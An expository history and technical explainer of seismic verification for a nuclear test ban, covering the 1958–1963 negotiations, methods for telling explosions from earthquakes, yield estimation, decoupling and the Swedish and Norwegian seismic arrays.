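# Sweden, Norway and other small states in the science of verifying a nuclear test ban

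## The test-ban problem and why it turned on seismology

A nuclear test ban needs a way to catch states that cheat. For explosions deep underground, this is mainly seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban in 1958. In 1963 they settled for a partial ban that left out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to police them. A complete ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), was not adopted until 1996 and is still not in force. In the decades between, Sweden, Norway and several other states without nuclear weapons became expert in detecting underground explosions, and their scientists helped to design the system that now monitors the world for them.

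### Why states wanted a ban

Governments test nuclear weapons to develop new designs, to check that existing ones still work and to learn what the explosions do. Pressure to stop testing came first from fallout. On 1 March 1954 the American Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb explosion at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, released about twice the energy its designers had expected. The wind carried radioactive debris over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*; the crew fell ill and one man died. A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, which had no nuclear weapons, called for a "standstill agreement" on tests. He was the first statesman to propose a ban, according to William Waldegrave, a British minister who wrote a history of the negotiations for the United Nations' *The Partial Test Ban* (1989).

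Supporters of a test ban feared fallout, and they also thought a ban might slow the arms race between the existing nuclear powers and keep more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

An explosion's yield is the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is 1,000 tonnes of TNT and a megaton is a million tonnes. Bravo had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Rainier, which the United States fired in Nevada in September 1957, was the first nuclear explosion fully contained underground and had a yield of 1.7 kilotons. The arguments of the next six years were mostly about explosions of one to twenty kilotons.

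A nuclear test in the open air is hard to hide, whatever its size. It sends out sound waves and a radio pulse, and it scatters radioactive debris that aircraft and ground stations can collect. Underwater tests can also be detected from far away because sound carries well through the ocean. When a test is underground, the rock deadens or traps nearly all of these signals and debris. If the explosion is deep enough to keep its debris below the surface, a distant observer can detect only its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce every day.

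### What a seismometer records

A seismometer records the motion of the ground beneath it. A distant earthquake or explosion sends out several kinds of waves at about the same moment, and they reach the seismometer at different times because they travel at different speeds. P waves (for "primary") arrive first. They cross the Earth's deep interior much as sound crosses air, by squeezing and stretching the material in their path. S waves ("secondary") shake the rock from side to side and are slower, so the gap between the two arrivals grows with distance. Surface waves travel along the outside of the Earth and arrive last, as long, slow oscillations. Seismologists can locate the event if enough stations record the P wave's arrival time.

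Seismologists state the size of an event as a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale: one unit more means ground motion ten times as large at the same distance. The figure that matters most for explosions is body-wave magnitude (mb), which they take from waves that travel through the interior. Turning it into a yield requires a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, quote two such formulas, with the yield Y in kilotons:

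- Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A seismic magnitude of 4.75 indicates an explosion of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan, because the rock around the explosion and along the path of the waves differs. Nobody knew this in 1958, when seismologists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion.

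The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, first announced that stations had detected the Rainier test no farther than 250 miles (400 km) away. Seismologists protested, and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 km based on a record from Alaska. But that record contained many other signals of the same size from the same day. Around the world, about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's. After seeing a signal on a record, an analyst must still work out which signals at which stations belong to the same event, locate the event, and decide whether it was an earthquake or a bomb.

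### The Conference of Experts

A Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to consider whether anyone could do this reliably. No neutral country took part, and Herbert Scoville, one of the American advisers, describes it in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

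The experts agreed fairly easily about explosions in air and water. For underground explosions, the design of the system depended on how small an explosion it had to catch, and the American scientists had no instructions on this. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), the most detailed history of the talks, shows how the number of stations depended on the size chosen. Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet side, proposed 100 to 110 "control posts". The Western scientists estimated that these would identify 90 per cent of 20-kiloton underground explosions but only 5 per cent of one-kiloton ones. Two young American physicists then calculated that identifying 90 per cent at one kiloton would take about 650 posts.

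They distinguished explosions from earthquakes by the direction of the P wave's first movement. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake usually pulls it inward in some directions. They wanted five stations to record this first movement clearly for each event. Since a station's staff could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, the West also refused to rely on stations that the suspected state ran alone.

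William Penney, the head of the British delegation, offered a compromise at about five kilotons, and the conference adopted a plan based on it. The plan called for some 180 posts, about ten of them on ships, with roughly ten seismometers and a staff of around thirty at each land post. The experts expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, and a team would have to inspect the sites of those events. James Fisk, the American chairman, had tried for days to learn from Washington whether this system carried an acceptable risk, but he got no answer, which left physicists to decide a question of policy.

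On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once formal negotiations began. All three powers hurried through their remaining tests, and the last American shot went off shortly before midnight on 30 October, the day before the talks began. The Soviet Union stopped soon after they opened. The pause, usually called the moratorium, lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. France did not join it and exploded its first device in Algeria in February 1960.

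### The quarrel over inspections

The Geneva plan lost its authority within months. In January 1959 American officials told the Soviet side that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected. They now believed the plan would work only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists put the number for those two countries at approximately zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to three separate estimates, each of which made a ban look harder to police. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the later count is about 7,500. He also underestimated what a network could detect and overestimated the size of explosion that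 a given magnitude indicated.

In the same months Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, argued that a country could cheat by firing a bomb in a huge cavity, which would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, a technique known as decoupling. The Soviet delegates were indignant that anyone would spend money on ways to evade a treaty, but they had to concede that the theory was sound.

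If instruments left many events in doubt, much depended on inspection. Only radioactive debris could prove that an explosion had been nuclear, and even at Rainier, where investigators knew exactly where to drill, they needed more than two months to find any. The United States wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. The Soviet Union regarded foreign teams on its soil as spies and wanted a veto. In early 1959 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested a compromise in which there would be no veto but only a small fixed number of inspections each year. From then on the two sides haggled over the number. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that smaller tests also stop for the time being, and later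 proposed three inspections a year.

New evidence was mixed. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico. Its signals were stronger than expected and reached Japan and Sweden. But the standard analysis placed it about 130 km deep instead of about 350 metres, and it would have passed as an earthquake under the criteria the Soviet Union had proposed. On the other hand, better records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40.

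The two sides came closest to agreement after the Cuban missile crisis. On 19 December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year, because he believed American officials had named such a figure in private. Kennedy replied that the figure had always been eight to ten. Jacobson and Stein report that the Americans firmly denied one of the conversations Khrushchev relied on but never denied another, between Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and Fedorov. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven. The Soviet Union stayed at three and would not discuss how an inspection would work until the West accepted that number.

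The complete ban probably failed for more reasons than the gap of four inspections a year between the two sides. Several senators had told Kennedy that they could not support even the draft treaty of 1962, so a compromise at five inspections might well have failed in Washington. Thomas Schmalberger remarks in his guide for diplomats, *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1991), that verification can also serve to hide a lack of political will. In 1963 the scientific doubt seems to have been real, but also to have suited people who wanted to go on testing.

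Khrushchev then withdrew the offer of inspections, and the negotiators in Moscow limited the ban to tests they could monitor from outside each other's territory. They agreed the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 25 July 1963, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but has no verification provisions. Underground tests remained legal as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Over the next three decades, six states carried out more than 1,500 of them.

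### The American research programme

The setback of January 1959 had one lasting result. The White House appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to ask how the Geneva plan could regain its lost ground without more manned posts. In its first report the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) picked out four promising methods:

- analysing surface waves as well as P waves;
- placing unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions;
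- using a hundred seismometers at each post instead of ten;
- lowering instruments into holes several thousand feet deep.

The panel added that governments had supported seismology less than many other sciences. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes a field that depended on a few dedicated people with minimal resources, and most observatories at the end of the Second World War lacked properly calibrated instruments. National support for pure seismology in the United States was about 0.7 million dollars a year. The panel outlined and received 18 million dollars a year, about twenty-five times as much.

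The money went into a programme called Vela Uniform, under the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). By 1970 it had spent about 450 million dollars, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, seismologists at the Norwegian institution NORSAR. Its best-known product was a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries. Because every station had the same calibrated instruments, seismologists could for the first time compare signal strengths across the globe with some confidence. By the late 1960s, Richards and Zavales conclude, seismology could do what the United States had asked of it in 1963, although nobody had built the 180 posts. Better science could remove an objection to a treaty, but governments still had to want one, and no complete ban followed for almost thirty years.

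### What was left for states without the bomb

Countries like Sweden and Norway had few resources compared with 450 million dollars, but their geography was useful. A Swedish station was among the few that recorded the first Soviet underground test, on 11 October 1961, and the rock of southern Norway carries signals from the Soviet Union unusually well. From March 1962 some of the smaller states also had seats at the talks, which had moved to a new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The committee included eight countries from outside the two alliances, among them Sweden and India.

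A seat at the talks did little for the eight on its own. When they offered a joint memorandum in 1962, several of their delegates declined to explain what it meant, partly because they feared getting into technical matters they didn't understand. They relied for the facts about detection on briefings from Wiesner, an official of one of the parties. According to Jacobson and Stein, when the eight drafted compromise proposals the next spring, American and Soviet diplomats seem to have pressed the eight's home governments to hold them back. Having their own seismologists could remedy the delegates' lack of technical knowledge and their reliance on Wiesner, but it is much less clear that it could help them resist such pressure.

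By contributing to a test ban, states with no nuclear weapons and small budgets could gain what may be called standing. This has four parts: a state's power to set the agenda, to shape the design of a system, to have its technical judgement heeded, and to affect the outcome. A state can have one without the others. Britain, by far the weakest of the three nuclear powers, supplied both the pattern for the 180 posts and the idea of an inspection quota, but did not get the complete ban that Macmillan wanted. Each part therefore needs its own proof. Evidence that a small state's scientists designed a good network does not by itself show that the state changed what the nuclear powers did.

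## How a seismogram separates an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts in Stockholm and Washington follow the same steps to find out whether someone has tested a nuclear bomb. They detect a signal, locate its source, estimate the depth, decide whether the source was an explosion, and estimate the yield if it was. Each step is harder for smaller explosions. Swedish and Norwegian seismologists became known in the 1970s mainly for developing methods for small events, for which the standard tests were often inconclusive.

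### From a signal to an event

Wind, traffic and ocean waves keep the ground moving slightly all the time, and a P wave shows on a record only if it is stronger than this noise. The test-ban treaty's network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), sends its records to an International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Computers there search the records for signals and group those that could have a common source, and analysts correct the resulting list. An event usually needs signals from at least three stations to be listed.

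Nearly everywhere on the continents, at least three of this network's main seismic stations should detect an event of mb 3.5 at least 90 per cent of the time, according to *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009), a review from Britain's test-monitoring centre at Blacknest. Adding stations from other networks lowers the threshold below 3 in many regions. But a lower threshold means more events to sort. Each year the world has about 7,000 earthquakes of mb 4 or more, over 20,000 of 3.5 or more and over 60,000 of 3 or more, plus a few hundred mining explosions above 3.

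To locate an event, a computer starts from a trial position and time and works out when the P wave should have reached each station. It then adjusts both until the predicted arrival times fit the recorded ones as closely as possible.

### Depth

No state could realistically place a bomb more than ten kilometres down, so any event that was certainly deeper was natural. But depth is hard to measure. P waves from a deep source reach all the distant stations slightly earlier than those from a shallow one, so an analyst who has only distant records can't tell from the arrival times whether the source was deep or was shallow and went off a moment sooner. Even with nearer stations, estimates are unreliable for anything shallower than 50 km, which includes every possible explosion. In the version that Bowers and Selby describe, the IDC's depth test allows a margin of about 20 km for errors in its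 model of the Earth, and it rules out only about 15 per cent of events as possible explosions.

Echoes can give a better estimate of depth. Part of the P wave first travels upward, bounces off the surface above the source and arrives after the direct wave, and the delay between the two gives the depth. Picking out these echoes routinely has proved harder than seismologists expected. A short-period surface wave called Rg indicates a source in the top three kilometres or so, but it rarely carries beyond 150 km. Many earthquakes are shallow too, so a shallow event could be either an earthquake or an explosion.

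### Body waves against surface waves

The best-known identification test, mb:Ms, compares two magnitudes of the same event. Seismologists measure body-wave magnitude (mb) from P waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from Rayleigh waves with a period of about 20 seconds. In the 1960s they noticed that an explosion usually has a smaller Ms than an earthquake with the same mb.

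India's nuclear test of 11 May 1998 had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 5.0 but a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of only 3.3. Ringdal (1975), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Seismic Event Magnitude from Network Data*, quotes an empirical rule that Ms is on average 0.8 below mb, with some scatter. By that rule, an ordinary event of mb 5.0 would have an Ms of about 4.2, so the Indian test's surface waves had roughly one-eighth of the normal strength.

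Stevens and Day (1985), in *The physical basis of mb:Ms and variable magnitude methods for earthquake/explosion discrimination*, used computer models of both kinds of source to find out why this works. They identified four causes:

- An explosion is over almost at once, while a large fault takes longer to slip and puts more of its energy into long waves.
- A fault, unlike an explosion, radiates unevenly in different directions.
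- The rock around the source affects how strongly it produces each kind of wave.
- The echo from the surface overlaps with the direct P wave and changes its size.

The first of these accounts for about half a magnitude unit of the separation for large events but none of it for small ones, because a small fault also slips quickly.

The mb:Ms test fails to some extent for small events. Bowers and Selby warn that it may not distinguish earthquakes from explosions at mb 4.5 and below, although some researchers find that the two groups remain distinct in Nevada. The Kazakhstan formula gives a yield of about 1.2 kilotons for an explosion of mb 4.5. North Korea's test of May 2009 had an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6, which placed it between the two groups, and it only narrowly stayed on the IDC's list of possible explosions. The conference abstract *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event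 Screening Criterion* (2015) notes that all three North Korean tests up to then had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb.

The mb:Ms test is based mostly on experience, because nobody fully understands how an explosion makes surface waves. Besides pushing on the rock, an explosion can release stress that was already there, much as a small earthquake does. This released stress is the usual explanation for why the Rayleigh waves from India's nuclear test arrived upside down compared with what a simple explosion would produce. But if the released stress can produce larger surface waves than the explosion itself, as Bowers and Selby remark, it is not clear why mb:Ms should work for explosions of any size.

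Surface waves from a large earthquake can last for hours and hide those from a test, as an earthquake in Afghanistan did with Pakistan's explosion of 30 May 1998. Analysts and computers can also attach a surface wave to the wrong event, and if the wave is large, it can make an explosion look like an earthquake. One widely used bulletin had a misattached wave for India's test, and some seismologists drew false conclusions from the error. *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (2022), a British study of the IDC's automatic processing, found three ways in which waves are still misattached.

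### When no surface wave appears

The Nordic countries had good records for testing mb:Ms. In *Initial Discrimination Results from the Norwegian Seismic Array*, Filson and Bungum (1971) applied it to 34 events in Central Asia. They identified ten as explosions and 22 as earthquakes, but could not classify the other two because noise hid the surface waves. They used a large array, a group of seismometers whose signals a computer combines to bring out weak waves. Most stations had no such array. Israelsson (1971), using records from the Hagfors Observatory in Sweden, considered mb:Ms the most efficient test but found it severely limited for small events because their surface waves were hard to detect.

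Explosions are the worst case because the surface waves that distinguish them from earthquakes by their weakness can be too weak to measure. An analyst may have a clear P wave from a suspicious event but no surface-wave magnitude (Ms) to compare it with.

Researchers at FOA, the Swedish defence research institute, used a missing surface wave to set an upper limit on Ms. The station would have recorded any surface wave larger than the noise, so the noise level determines that limit. Suppose an event has an mb of 4.8 and the noise would have hidden any surface wave with an Ms below 3.3. By the rule that Ringdal quotes, an earthquake of that mb would have an Ms of about 4.0. If the record shows no surface wave, Ms was at most 3.3, which is low for an earthquake, so the event looks like an explosion. For an event of mb 4.0 at the same noise level, a missing surface wave would be very weak evidence,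 because an earthquake's surface wave would probably also have been too small to detect.

The institute's report, *Seismic event identification by negative evidence*, treated this as a problem in decision theory and calculated how the detection limits for P waves and surface waves affect both the chance of identifying an explosion and the number of false alarms. For North American events recorded at Hagfors, negative evidence extended the mb:Ms method to events about half a magnitude unit smaller. By the Kazakhstan formula, this corresponds to explosions with between a fifth and a quarter of the yield.

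The method depends on knowing the noise at the right moment, and it will misclassify an earthquake as an explosion if the earthquake produces weak surface waves. In the late 1990s Kvaerna (1999), at NORSAR, began to adapt a related technique to surface waves in order to estimate continuously the largest Ms that could have gone undetected, including while the waves from a big earthquake were still dying away.

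### Stations that recorded nothing

Frode Ringdal, who worked at NORSAR for most of his career, developed a way to calculate a seismic event's magnitude that takes into account which stations detected no signal. He set out the method in a 1975 report, which he wrote at the American company Texas Instruments for the Pentagon, and published it in a journal in 1976.

Seismologists usually found an event's magnitude by averaging the figures from all the stations that had detected it. This overestimates the magnitude of small events. Suppose an event has a true magnitude of 4.5, and the figures at individual stations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. If every station can detect only signals of at least 4.7, about three in ten will detect the event. Those will be the stations where the signal happened to be strong, so their average will be nearly 5.0.

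Ringdal's solution was to include the other seven. He assumed that station magnitudes follow a normal distribution around the true magnitude μ, with standard deviation σ. A station that detects the event supplies a magnitude mᵢ. One that does not supplies only a limit aᵢ, the magnitude that its noise would have hidden. The likelihood of the whole set of observations is then

L = ∏ (1/σ) φ((mᵢ − μ)/σ) × ∏ Φ((aᵢ − μ)/σ)

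The first product covers the stations that detected the event, and the second covers those that did not. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The maximum-likelihood magnitude is the value of μ that makes L largest. It is never higher than the ordinary average, and equals it only when every station detected the event.

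Ringdal tested maximum-likelihood magnitude estimates on about 60 aftershocks that struck near the border between Soviet Tajikistan and China in August 1974. He used 13 ordinary stations and left the large Norwegian array out of the calculation to check the results against it. The ordinary average magnitudes hardly fell below 5.0, however small the event was according to the array. The maximum-likelihood estimates matched the array's magnitudes much better and levelled off at least half a magnitude unit lower than the ordinary averages.

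The method also changed the estimated number of small earthquakes. Seismologists describe this number with the formula log N = A − B·M, where N is the number of events above magnitude M. For surface-wave magnitudes of more than 1,000 events, measured by a network of 11 stations, ordinary averaging gave a slope B of 0.93 and maximum likelihood gave 0.85. If the two counts agree at one magnitude, the steeper slope predicts about 45 per cent more earthquakes two units below it. The difference matters for a test ban because every small earthquake is a possible false alarm. The lower slope matched the results from the Norwegian array for three Asian regions, though Ringdal thought the close agreement was partly a coincidence.

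The correction works only if someone measures the noise at the stations that reported no signal and has a reasonable estimate of σ. Other seismologists also studied the problem, and most of the studies listed in Ringdal's *Study of magnitudes, seismicity and earthquake detectability using a global network* (1984) found the bias significant, especially at low magnitudes. Decades later, Peacock and Bowers applied maximum likelihood to North Korea's explosions in *Estimating unbiased magnitudes for the announced DPRK nuclear tests, 2006-2016* (2017). For the 2009 test, 45 stations supplied an mb but only 15 supplied an Ms. Averaging those 15 Ms values would tend to overstate the surface waves and make the explosion look more like an earthquake.

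### P waves against S waves

For events too small for mb:Ms, seismologists turned to regional records, made within about 3,000 km of the source, to compare the P waves with the S waves. An earthquake shears the rock and so produces strong S waves. An explosion squeezes the rock outward and produces mainly P waves, so its P/S ratio should be higher.

In practice, explosions make S waves too, and researchers disagree about how. Some P waves may become S waves at the surface above the shot, and cracks around the cavity may produce more. The test works well at frequencies above about 2 hertz (cycles per second) and poorly at lower ones. One proposed explanation is that the strength of an explosion's S waves starts to drop off at a lower frequency than that of its P waves. If so, analysts need higher frequencies for smaller explosions, and high frequencies fade quickly with distance.

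Local geology also changes the ratio. Norwegian seismologists found that P waves from a single distant event differed in strength by a factor of up to eight across their large array, while the S waves hardly varied. In a network in Kyrgyzstan, P waves varied by a factor of 20. Analysts therefore average over several stations where they can, and use past earthquakes in each region to correct for the path the waves travelled. Kremenetskaya (1998), in a NORSAR report, still judged the ratio promising but not reliable enough, and hoped instead that surface waves recorded nearby could extend mb:Ms to events of mb 3.0 to 3.5.

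The ratio can be very effective where good records of both kinds of event exist. Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, compared North Korea's six tests with six aftershocks. They found a negligible chance of confusing the two at frequencies between 6 and 12 hertz. But the events all happened close together, so their waves crossed nearly the same rock. An analyst would not have this advantage with the first explosion in a new place.

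### How well machine learning sorts small events

Recent classifiers do better than the P/S ratio in the regions they were trained on. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, trained a neural network on small earthquakes and chemical explosions from four parts of the United States. They measured how often it would rank a random explosion as more explosion-like than a random earthquake. The network scored 0.99 on records from the regions in its training data, against 0.872 for the P/S ratio alone. When they tested on a region left out of the training data, the network did much worse and the P/S ratio only slightly worse. A combination of the two did best.

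Later work shows the same pattern. Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026), in *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, classified 97.56 per cent of 900 records correctly as earthquakes, quarry blasts or noise. Most of the earthquakes were only of magnitude 1 to 2, but the training data and the 900 records all came from the Pacific Northwest. At the Kiruna mine in northern Sweden, Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, reached at least 90 per cent with a network trained on local events. The P/S ratio did worse, and a network trained in the United States fell short of 90 per cent there. The reason may be the geology, or that Kiruna's miners fire a series of charges 800 to 900 metres down, whereas the American explosions were single shots near the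 surface.

A model trained at one seismic station may not work at another, even nearby. In the Czech mining district of Ostrava, *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025) found that a model trained on older records was useless at another station in the same area. Models trained on data from that station separated blasts from mining tremors very well but recognised only 70 to 80 per cent of natural earthquakes. That is good enough to pick out candidates for an analyst, but not to run unattended.

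Most of these figures concern quarry and mine blasts. There are far fewer records of nuclear explosions, and they come from a handful of test sites. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, kept the sites and tests in their training data separate from those used to check the result, and reached about 90 per cent. Adding measurements based on seismology brought only small gains. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* (2024) reports a rise from 82 to 99 per cent on known American tests with a new statistical method. The model in *Classifying Seismic Events* (2026) reached 99.8 per cent, but it relied on the depth, magnitude and position in an earthquake catalogue, so it would be of little help if a government tested somewhere unexpected.

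High accuracy can also mislead because earthquakes are so common. With 20,000 a year of mb 3.5 or more, a method that gets one in a hundred wrong would raise 200 false alarms, more than the experts of 1958 expected for five-kiloton explosions. Analysts avoid this by combining tests. Bowers and Selby conclude from a decade of doubtful cases that a careful combination is usually enough, though no single method always works. For now, machine learning seems most useful as one more test and as an aid in the first step, detecting signals. Eos reported in July 2026 that Köhler and colleagues had used 30 years of records from NORSAR and other operators to train a model that detects weak signals more reliably than older techniques. It detected P waves well in new areas, but not S waves.

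### From magnitude to yield

Once analysts have decided an event was an explosion, they can estimate its yield Y from its magnitude mb, using one of the formulas Richards and Zavales quote, which have the form mb = a + b log Y. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield.

For an explosion of mb 4.0 in the hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75, so log Y = (4.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −0.6, and Y is 0.25 kilotons, or 250 tonnes. If the magnitude is uncertain by 0.2 either way, the yield could be anything from about 140 to 460 tonnes. The choice of constants matters even more, since those for Nevada give about 1,250 tonnes for the same magnitude, five times as much. This difference was central to a later dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded an agreed limit.

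At mb 3.5, which the IMS can detect almost everywhere on land, the Kazakhstan formula gives a yield of about 55 tonnes and the Nevada formula about 300. Both are far below the five kilotons that the experts of 1958 had hoped to detect. The estimates are rough, however, because seismologists fitted the formulas mostly to larger explosions.

### Decoupling

All these yields are for a bomb set tightly in rock. In a large cavity, much of the energy heats and compresses the air instead, so the explosion pushes the rock less hard and the seismic signal is weaker. Albert Latter proposed this method of evasion, called decoupling.

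The main experiment was in a salt dome in Mississippi, where in 1964 the United States fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton explosion that left a cavity about 34 metres across. Two years later it fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion, inside that cavity. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than the same device would have produced if packed in salt. The American seismologist Dengler (2026) gives a similar upper figure of nearly 100 times. A 70-fold reduction lowers the magnitude by about 1.8, so a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock would drop from mb 4.45 to about 2.6, well below what the IMS can reliably detect.

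Decoupling is therefore a serious problem for a treaty that bans explosions of every size, but it is hard to do on a large scale. The volume of the cavity has to grow with the yield. At Sterling's proportions, a five-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 80 metres across, and the builders would have to remove more than 250,000 cubic metres of salt unnoticed. Salt is the easiest material for this, but not every country has a suitable deposit where it could test in secret. The builders would also have to keep radioactive gas from leaking out, and trust that no nearby station was more sensitive than they thought.

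Analysts can allow for possible decoupling by giving two upper limits on the yield. Richards (2015) quotes an assessment of a suspected test, based on telephone advice from NORSAR. The assessment put the yield at less than 50 tons, or perhaps up to 200 tons with some decoupling.

### Nuclear or chemical

A seismogram cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. A large chemical charge fired all at once produces much the same waves as a nuclear device of equal yield. This hardly matters for an event of several kilotons, since few people have any reason to set off thousands of tonnes of chemical explosive in one hole. At 50 or 100 tonnes, an industrial or military explanation is much more plausible. Proof has to come from radioactive material, such as xenon gas that seeps out of the ground.

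The IDC only screens out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear, and does not try to identify the rest. The test-ban treaty leaves any accusation to the member states. Ringdal and colleagues point out that this differs from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose own staff assess whether states are keeping their commitments. A government that wants its own view of a suspicious event therefore needs people who can read the seismic records.

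## Seismic arrays and the Nordic methods for detecting small explosions

The P wave from a small explosion thousands of kilometres away is often weaker than the noise at a single seismometer. An array of seismometers can make it detectable. Sweden and Norway each had an array working by the early 1970s. Over the next twenty years, Norwegian seismologists worked out how to locate an event from one site, how to combine data from several arrays automatically, and how to estimate the largest explosion that could have gone undetected in any given minute.

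### Beamforming

A wave from a distant source crosses an array as a nearly straight front and reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time. Beamforming corrects for these differences in three steps:

1. Assume a direction and a speed for the front, and calculate how much earlier or later it should reach each sensor than the centre of the array.
2. Shift each sensor's record by that amount, so that the wave falls at the same moment on all of them.
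3. Add the shifted records together. Seismologists call the sum a beam.

The speed in the first step is how fast the wavefront sweeps along the ground. It is higher than the wave's speed through the rock because the wave comes up at an angle. In *Continuous threshold monitoring of the Novaya Zemlya test site*, Kvaerna and Ringdal (1990) used 10.4 km per second for P waves that reach southern Norway from Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site. At that speed, a wave takes about 0.3 seconds to cross an array 3 km wide and more than ten seconds to cross one 110 km wide.

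Adding N matching signals makes the wave N times as large. Noise that is unrelated from one sensor to the next partly cancels, so its typical size grows only by a factor of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √N, which is 5 for an array of 25 sensors. Since log 5 is about 0.7, the array can detect events about 0.7 magnitude units smaller than a single seismometer could. By the Kazakhstan formula, an explosion that much smaller has less than an eighth of the yield.

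In practice √N is usually the upper limit on the gain in signal-to-noise ratio. Sensors too close together record much the same noise, which then adds up just as the signal does. If they are too far apart, the rock under each one distorts the wave differently and the shifted signals no longer match. The best spacing depends on the wavelength, so an array that works well at low frequencies can be poor at high ones.

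A computer can also use the method to find where a wave came from. It tries many combinations of direction and speed and keeps the one that gives the strongest beam. The direction points back to the source, and the speed helps to identify the type of wave, since P waves sweep across an array faster than S waves.

### Hagfors, NOA and NORESS

The three main Nordic arrays differed greatly in size. The gains below are the maximum possible under the square-root rule, counting one record per Hagfors station.

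| Array | Working from | Layout | Highest gain | In magnitude units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagfors, Sweden | 1969 | 3 stations in a triangle | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| NOA, Norway | 1971 | 132 short-period sensors, 110 km across | 11.5 | 1.1 |
| NOA after its reduction | 1976 | 42 short-period sensors | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| NORESS, Norway | 1984 | 25 sensors, about 3 km across | 5 | 0.7 |

Sweden put its observatory in the forests of Värmland, near the Norwegian border. In *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*, Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic describe a long geological search, which led to a site on uniform granite about 10 km north of the town of Hagfors, far from industry but connected to the power grid. Local people called the observatory the "Secret house". One of its purposes was to share data with other countries.

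The other two stations were at Äppelbo and Stöllet. Hellesen, Persson and Gibbons explain in *Digitization and analysis of printed seismograms from aftershocks* that a loop of magnetic tape held the most recent signals, and a plotter drew them on a paper roll 40 cm wide only when a trigger was set off. Combining three records into a beam strengthens a signal only slightly relative to the noise, so Hagfors depended more on its quiet site and on careful analysis, such as the Swedish work on missing surface waves. Its operators rebuilt it in 2001 with ten new sensor sites.

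NOA was a much bigger project. The Norwegian defence research establishment, FFI, built it between 1968 and 1970, mostly with American money. FFI modelled it on LASA, an American array in Montana with 525 sensors spread over 200 km. In 1967 a committee of Nordic experts had estimated that a LASA-type array could lower the detection threshold by up to 1.5 magnitude units, slightly more than the 1.4 that the square-root rule allows for 525 sensors.

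The designers had about two months in early 1968 to fix the layout, and changed it drastically several times after computer simulations. They settled on 22 subarrays, each about 8 km wide, with six short-period seismometers for P waves and one long-period instrument for surface waves. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the builders needed agreements with 750 landowners for the cable trenches and vaults. They also drilled 60-metre holes at the centres of the inner subarrays, but found that the lower noise at depth did not justify the cost, so they did not drill the rest.

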